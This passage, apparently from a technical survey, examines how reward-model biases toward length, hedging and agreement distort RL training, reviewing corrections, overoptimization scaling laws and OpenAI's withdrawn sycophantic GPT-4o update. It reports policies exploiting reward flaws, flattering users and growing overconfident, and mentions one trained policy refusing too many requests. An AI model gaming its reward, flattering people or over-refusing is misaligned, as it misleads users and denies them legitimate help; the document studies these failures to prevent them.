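These corrections kept average accuracy on RewardBench 2 within a point of its original 70.1 per cent, but they sometimes changed the scale of the scores. For one Skywork model, the hedging correction reduced the average score gap between preferred and rejected replies from 20.2 to 5.2, although no Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. With the same β, the KL penalty would then be almost four times as strong relative to the reward. A policy trained on the corrected reward might therefore look less biased only because it had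 stayed closer to the reference model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of a reward before and after any such correction.

### Other corrections

The score is a weighted sum of the activations, so removing a direction from them is equivalent to changing the weights. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights. For each feature, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, it finds the direction from how the activations vary with a learned measure of that feature, and prepares an edit. It then chooses which edits to apply to a new dataset by how strongly the dataset's scores depend on each feature. This choice doesn't require knowing which replies people prefer.

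One study tested five reward models on pairs of replies in which style conflicts with what people preferred. The original models chose the preferred reply in only 32.8 per cent of these pairs. Editing the models raised this to 50.8 per cent, about what random choice would achieve. The gain depended heavily on the direction used for the edit. With one edit per dataset, the study's method gained 15.7 points, while a more obvious choice, the direction that the study's network uses to reconstruct the feature, gained 0.4.

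Another approach fits a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. Fein and colleagues tested one such method, post-hoc reward calibration (published in 2025), on 64 replies to each of 512 prompts. Across all replies, it reduced the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and after the correction all four newer models tended to give shorter replies higher scores.

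Much of the pooled correlation probably came from differences between prompts. If prompts that call for long answers get higher scores, length and reward will be correlated even if length never affects the choice between two replies to the same prompt. Such differences don't change which reply best-of-N picks, but subtracting a length penalty to remove them reorders replies to the same prompt. Pooling can also mislead an audit. On RewardBench 2, pooled scores rise with length for all four newer models, although the controlled test found that these models penalise verbosity.

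Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, show how average accuracy can hide overcorrection. They applied the same curve-fitting method to a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy fell from 88.4 to 59.6 per cent on pairs where the better reply also had the more attractive style, and rose from 49.8 to 80.1 per cent on pairs where the better reply was plainer. Overall accuracy, which also includes pairs of similar style, stayed at 71.3 per cent.

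Their own method finds the neurons whose activity is most closely related to length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes those neurons, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, at their median values. It mostly avoided the trade-off but changed little. On another benchmark, it raised the same reward model's accuracy from 86.7 to 86.8 per cent, while a penalty of 0.001 per character raised it to 89.7 per cent.

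### Which uses the findings affect

If a reward model's accuracy falls when only length, hedging or position changes, this proves that the bias reorders replies, because stretching the scale or adding a constant to every score for a prompt can't change which of two replies scores higher. The tests don't measure the size of the bias in points of reward, which determines how much harm it does under a KL penalty. The bias is harmless on a prompt where every reply has the feature to the same degree, because it adds the same amount to every score.

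| Finding | Kind of distortion | Uses it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps too large by a common factor | Stretched scale | Fixed KL penalty, fixed weight on cost |
| Calibration error left after rescaling the gaps | Stretched scale, reordering or both | Gambles, KL penalty and weighing against cost; also best-of-N if replies change places |
| Scores not comparable between prompts | Mainly a shift that depends only on the prompt | Fixed cut-offs, pooling replies to different prompts |
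| Length, hedging and position biases | Reordering | All |
| Agreement with a wrong user | Reordering | All |
| Correlation with a model's style | Reordering, prompt-only shift or real quality | All, if it reorders replies |

The style test belongs in two categories because it pooled replies to different prompts. Repeating the test among replies to a single prompt would remove the shift that depends only on the prompt, although the replies could still differ in quality.

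### Replies outside the audit

An audit scores a fixed set of replies, and a policy optimised against the reward will produce different ones. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a phrase that adds 3 points to its score. Only 0.2 per cent of randomly chosen pairs include such a reply, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if replies with and without the phrase are otherwise alike, training with a KL penalty at β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of such a reply by exp(12), or about 163,000, and the optimal policy uses the phrase 99.4 per cent of the time. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can certify that a correction has removed a bias without creating another problem.

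A reward model's benchmark accuracy also does not reliably predict how well the resulting policy will perform. Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to label training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest benchmark accuracy, at 96.6 per cent, while a 2-billion-parameter one with their correction reached 89.1 per cent. But the Llama model trained with the smaller model's labels did slightly better in comparisons with GPT-4, winning 50.1 per cent of the time, while the one trained with the larger model's labels won 49.6 per cent.

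An audit can also exaggerate a problem if it tests replies unlike those the reward model will score in use. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 solutions to each of 807 school mathematics problems, then used each reward model to pick the best. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, but nearly all of the gain came from the old DeBERTa model. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the four newer models, even though three of them had improved by 8 to 19 points on the artificially verbose solutions. Their scores had almost no correlation with length among the 64 ordinary solutions to a problem, so there was little bias to remove.

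## What happens when models are trained on distorted rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one fixed reward model as the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. As a policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew, its true reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the divergence, and then fell.

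Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the win rate of the trained model follows the curve

d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

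How far a policy can usefully move also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, and prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so no method can do better than picking the best of these. If 300 comparisons bear on a prompt, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations, and doubling the data raises it only to 3.8. With 300 such comparisons, allowing a KL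 divergence above 6.4 doesn't raise the limit.

The bound is the same for error-free comparisons, which contain only ordinal information, and for noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this shape fitted the measured gains with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent. The bound limits the gain but doesn't determine how quickly training approaches that limit.

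### Slow learning and wrong optima

Two reward models with the same ranking can train a policy at very different speeds, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show. The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number θ(y) for each reply y, which gives each reply a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). Without a KL penalty, training changes θ(y) at a rate proportional to

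π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

If the replies the policy is likely to give all have nearly the same score, these rates are close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues therefore study the reward variance, the average squared difference between a reply's score and the policy's average score.

Suppose a policy initially gives replies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares three rewards for training it. The last column shows how fast the average true reward rises at the start of training.

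| Reward used in training | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Initial rate of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.056 |
| Accurate but bunched | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.001 |
| Inaccurate but spread out | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.028 |

The inaccurate reward ranks the useless reply A above the decent reply B, yet it improves the policy about 27 times as fast as the bunched reward. Without a KL penalty, all three rewards have the same optimal policy, which is always to give C. The bunched reward therefore only slows training, and enough training would still reach that policy.

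With a fixed KL penalty, however, bunching the rewards changes the optimal policy. At β = 0.25, the optimal policy under the true reward multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A by about 55, while under the bunched reward it multiplies them by only 1.08. Further training can't help, because the optimum under the bunched reward is close to the reference model.

Multiplying the bunched scores by 50 would fix both problems here, but Razin and colleagues rule this out by limiting all rewards to between −1 and 1. A reward model's scores can span this whole range and still be bunched together for the likely replies, for example if it gives −1 to gibberish that the policy almost never produces. GRPO should avoid most of the slowdown in this example because it standardises the scores within each group.

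For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Earlier work had shown that a low variance makes the gradient small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, which rules out the gradient growing quickly once training starts.

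For the simple policies with one number per reply, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that orders almost every pair of replies wrongly can be fast. The fast model scores one very good reply, y, far above all the others and gets the rest of the order wrong. Training with it takes time at most proportional to 1/π(y), where π(y) is the starting probability of y. This model is useless for a policy that practically never produces y, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

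These theorems show only what is possible. To see whether the effect occurs in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with RLOO. This method subtracts from each reply's score the average score of the other replies to the same prompt, but doesn't divide by the spread. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, trained five reward models on its preferences, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. On a common scale, the reward variance was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the five trained models, 0.26 for the true reward, and 0.11 for the sixth model.

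The five trained models ordered only 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own replies correctly. The sixth model ordered every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate models typically reached a given level of true reward at a lower KL divergence. The spread of the scores therefore mattered most early on, while ranking errors mattered more as training continued.

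After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. There were too few reward models for these figures to be precise, and the sixth model, which was designed to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlation with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

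The same study trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Selecting attempts and learning from them

A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are. But a reward model that does well at best-of-N may still be a poor choice for training, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found with programming agents in *SWE-RM*. Their reward models read the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a bug and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the attempt succeeded.

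Two of these models were almost equally good at selecting attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as the reward in training, the first produced steady improvement, while the second made training unstable until it collapsed. The first also had a calibration error about a third as large and a 0.095 higher AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt scores above a random failed one. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses every attempt's score, so errors in the scores of lower-ranked attempts also affect it.

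Shum and colleagues found the same divergence when they varied the proportion of successful attempts in a reward model's training data. For their strongest agent, the model's calibration error ranged from 12 to 54 per cent, but the success rate when it selected one of 32 attempts stayed between 69 and 72 per cent.

They then trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with four different rewards. One reward came from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. The table gives the success rates on four sets of programming tasks.

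| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Unit tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward is SWE-RM's score, plus 1 if the attempt passes the tests and minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failing attempt can never earn a higher reward than a passing one. The reward model can only separate passing attempts from each other and failing attempts from each other, which limits the harm from its errors.

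The poorly calibrated model was about as good at selection as SWE-RM, but it was trained on 5,000 attempts instead of about 100,000, and its AUC was lower. Applying the same increasing function to all scores doesn't change the AUC, so this model must have ranked more attempts in the wrong order, not just stretched the scale. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of misordering from those of poor calibration. Some of the ordering errors may have been harmless, because AUC pools attempts at different tasks. Adding a constant to all the scores on one task can lower the AUC, but the constant cancels in training because GSPO, like GRPO, standardises scores within each group of attempts at the same task.

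Shum and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that calibration matters because a calibrated reward gives the same expected update as the true outcomes, but this holds only if all attempts with the same score are equally likely to succeed. A reward model that gives every attempt the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet training on it changes nothing. Halving every score spoils the calibration but leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged. Errors in how the attempts are ranked are therefore a more convincing explanation for the collapse than poor calibration alone.

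### A length penalty and its side effects

When a developer tries to correct for a reward model's known bias towards one feature, the policy may exploit another feature instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they produced an example by penalising length.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the reply (a token is a word or part of a word). They did twelve runs, with four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. Each group had four replies of at most 256 tokens, and β was 0.02. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on open questions from TriviaQA, where the model also had to state its confidence.

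| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended. It also made the model less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. The model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction had worked.

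The changes at λ = 8 are statistically significant, but their size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy on open questions runs from 29 to 52 per cent. At λ = 4, the shift towards overconfidence is borderline significant. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence.

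Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, because hedges add length and reward models already tend to score them lower. They didn't test whether the trained policies' scores depended more on confidence, or whether the policies refused to answer more often. Another possible cause is that the penalty weakened the reward model's influence, which under GRPO shrinks as the length term varies more within a group. That would explain a loss of accuracy even if the penalty didn't push the policies towards confidence.

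Lamparth and colleagues also had reason to expect more sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty might favour endorsement. But in the training runs, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected did not change significantly. It was 65 per cent before training and 58, 65 and 60 per cent after training with the three penalties. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues with the same kind of penalty, in which the policy ended up refusing too many requests. The side effects of a correction are therefore hard to predict from the correction alone.

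### Why an audit can't certify a correction

No audit on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction will succeed, replace one bias with another, or remove something useful. Lamparth and colleagues prove this using normal distributions, and a simplified version of their proof follows.

Let each reply have a quality, a length and a degree of confidence, all with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among the reference model's replies. The true reward is the quality. The learned reward adds 0.5 × length and something for confidence, and the correction removes the length term. If the three features follow a joint normal distribution, the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty implies that the correction changes the policy's average of each feature by

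−(0.5/β) × (the feature's correlation with length among the reference model's replies).

The table applies this formula to four reference models, with β = 0.5.

| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Success with a side effect |
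| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so an audit on one fixed set of replies gives the same result for each row, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every reply. In the third row, the reference model's longer replies are better and less confident, so a policy that stops favoring length produces replies that are worse and more confident.

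The proof relies on the audit's replies coming from somewhere other than the reference model, as they usually do in public benchmarks. In this example, an auditor who sampled replies from the reference model could measure the correlations and predict the outcome. Audits on other replies can still be informative on average. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. A reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the resulting policy did under best-of-N, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning with PPO.

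According to a companion theorem, one can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction on true reward and on every other feature that might be a bias. This follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes. Both measurements are hard in practice, because the true reward needs a substitute and a bias that nobody has listed will go unnoticed. They recommend testing a correction on at least two reference models from different families, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

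By this standard, none of the 30 published correction methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed has been shown to succeed. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others improved the results of trained or selected replies, but their developers did not measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. For the remaining thirteen, the developers did not measure the correction's effect on the policy's true reward, or did not isolate it from other changes. No paper in the survey measured the resulting policy's confidence. The standard is demanding, and a method that has not met it may still work.

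One of their own tests applied the curve-fitting correction for length from the earlier audits to best-of-64 selection on school mathematics problems. The correction lowered the accuracy of the selected solutions from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for one of the five reward models and changed it by at most 0.6 points for the other four.

### Editing the reward model before training

Liu and colleagues had better results with BiasReducer, their method of editing a reward model's final weights. They trained two policies with GRPO for 80 rounds, one using the original 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model and the other using an edited version that combined corrections for several features. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged replies to 100 new prompts.

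| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality, from 1 to 10 | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

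Training on the original reward made both policies wordier and slightly more sycophantic. The edit prevented most or all of this without lowering judged quality. With 100 prompts, the differences in verbosity are a little more than twice their standard error. The difference in sycophancy is just as clear for Llama, but for Qwen it amounts to four replies.

A smaller reward scale alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because GRPO normally cancels any overall change of scale. Qwen's quality also rose more under the edited reward than under the original, which would be surprising if the policy had only changed less.

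For Qwen, the edit reduced verbose replies more in training than in selection. When both versions of the reward model chose from the same sets of 16, 64 or 256 replies, the edit lowered the share of verbose replies by 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with 16 points after training. For Llama, the reduction was 12 to 15 points in selection and 15 points after training.

Differences between the reward models probably explain much of the contrast with the length penalty. The Mistral model had a strong bias toward long replies, and training on it lengthened Qwen's replies by a fifth. Without a penalty, training on the Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used lengthened replies by only 12 tokens, and in the earlier audit that model was already less accurate when the correct answer was verbose. The penalty therefore had little bias to correct and mostly added a bias against long replies.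 Liu and colleagues also chose the strength of each edit so that accuracy on held-out preference data fell by no more than two percentage points, whereas the length penalties were fixed in advance.

The BiasReducer results still don't meet the standard that Lamparth and colleagues propose. The judge was asked about verbosity, sycophancy and unsupported confidence, but the published training results omit unsupported confidence. Confidence is the feature that shifted in the length-penalty experiment, so a similar substitution could have gone unreported.

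### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine its training techniques and steer the model away from sycophancy. *Expanding on sycophancy*, a longer account that Willison (2025) quoted on 2 May, describes what the company thought had gone wrong in training.

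The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Some reports went further than OpenAI did. The news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, for example, attributes the weakening to the thumbs signal alone. OpenAI blames the combined changes and gives that signal as an example. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part.

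The explanation is consistent with how rewards add. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of two new signals reduces that lead by 0.6 points. The honest reply still leads by 0.4 points with either signal alone, but trails by 0.2 with both. Testing the changes one at a time would miss this reversal, although with a KL penalty, flattery would already become more common after the first change. The reversal can happen even if nothing is wrong with the primary reward and each new signal is useful on most prompts. OpenAI did not publish the weights or the training method, so nobody outside the company can check whether this is what happened.

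A single case like this shows that a failure can get past a leading developer's checks and reach a system with 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's count. We can't estimate from it how common such failures are, since companies have no reason to describe the updates that went well. We also can't identify the cause, because OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time.

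The checks before the launch had the same weakness as the audits of corrected reward models. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, offline evaluations missed the sycophancy, and testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live traffic. Those tests could not independently check the thumbs signal, because both measured how much users liked the replies at the time.
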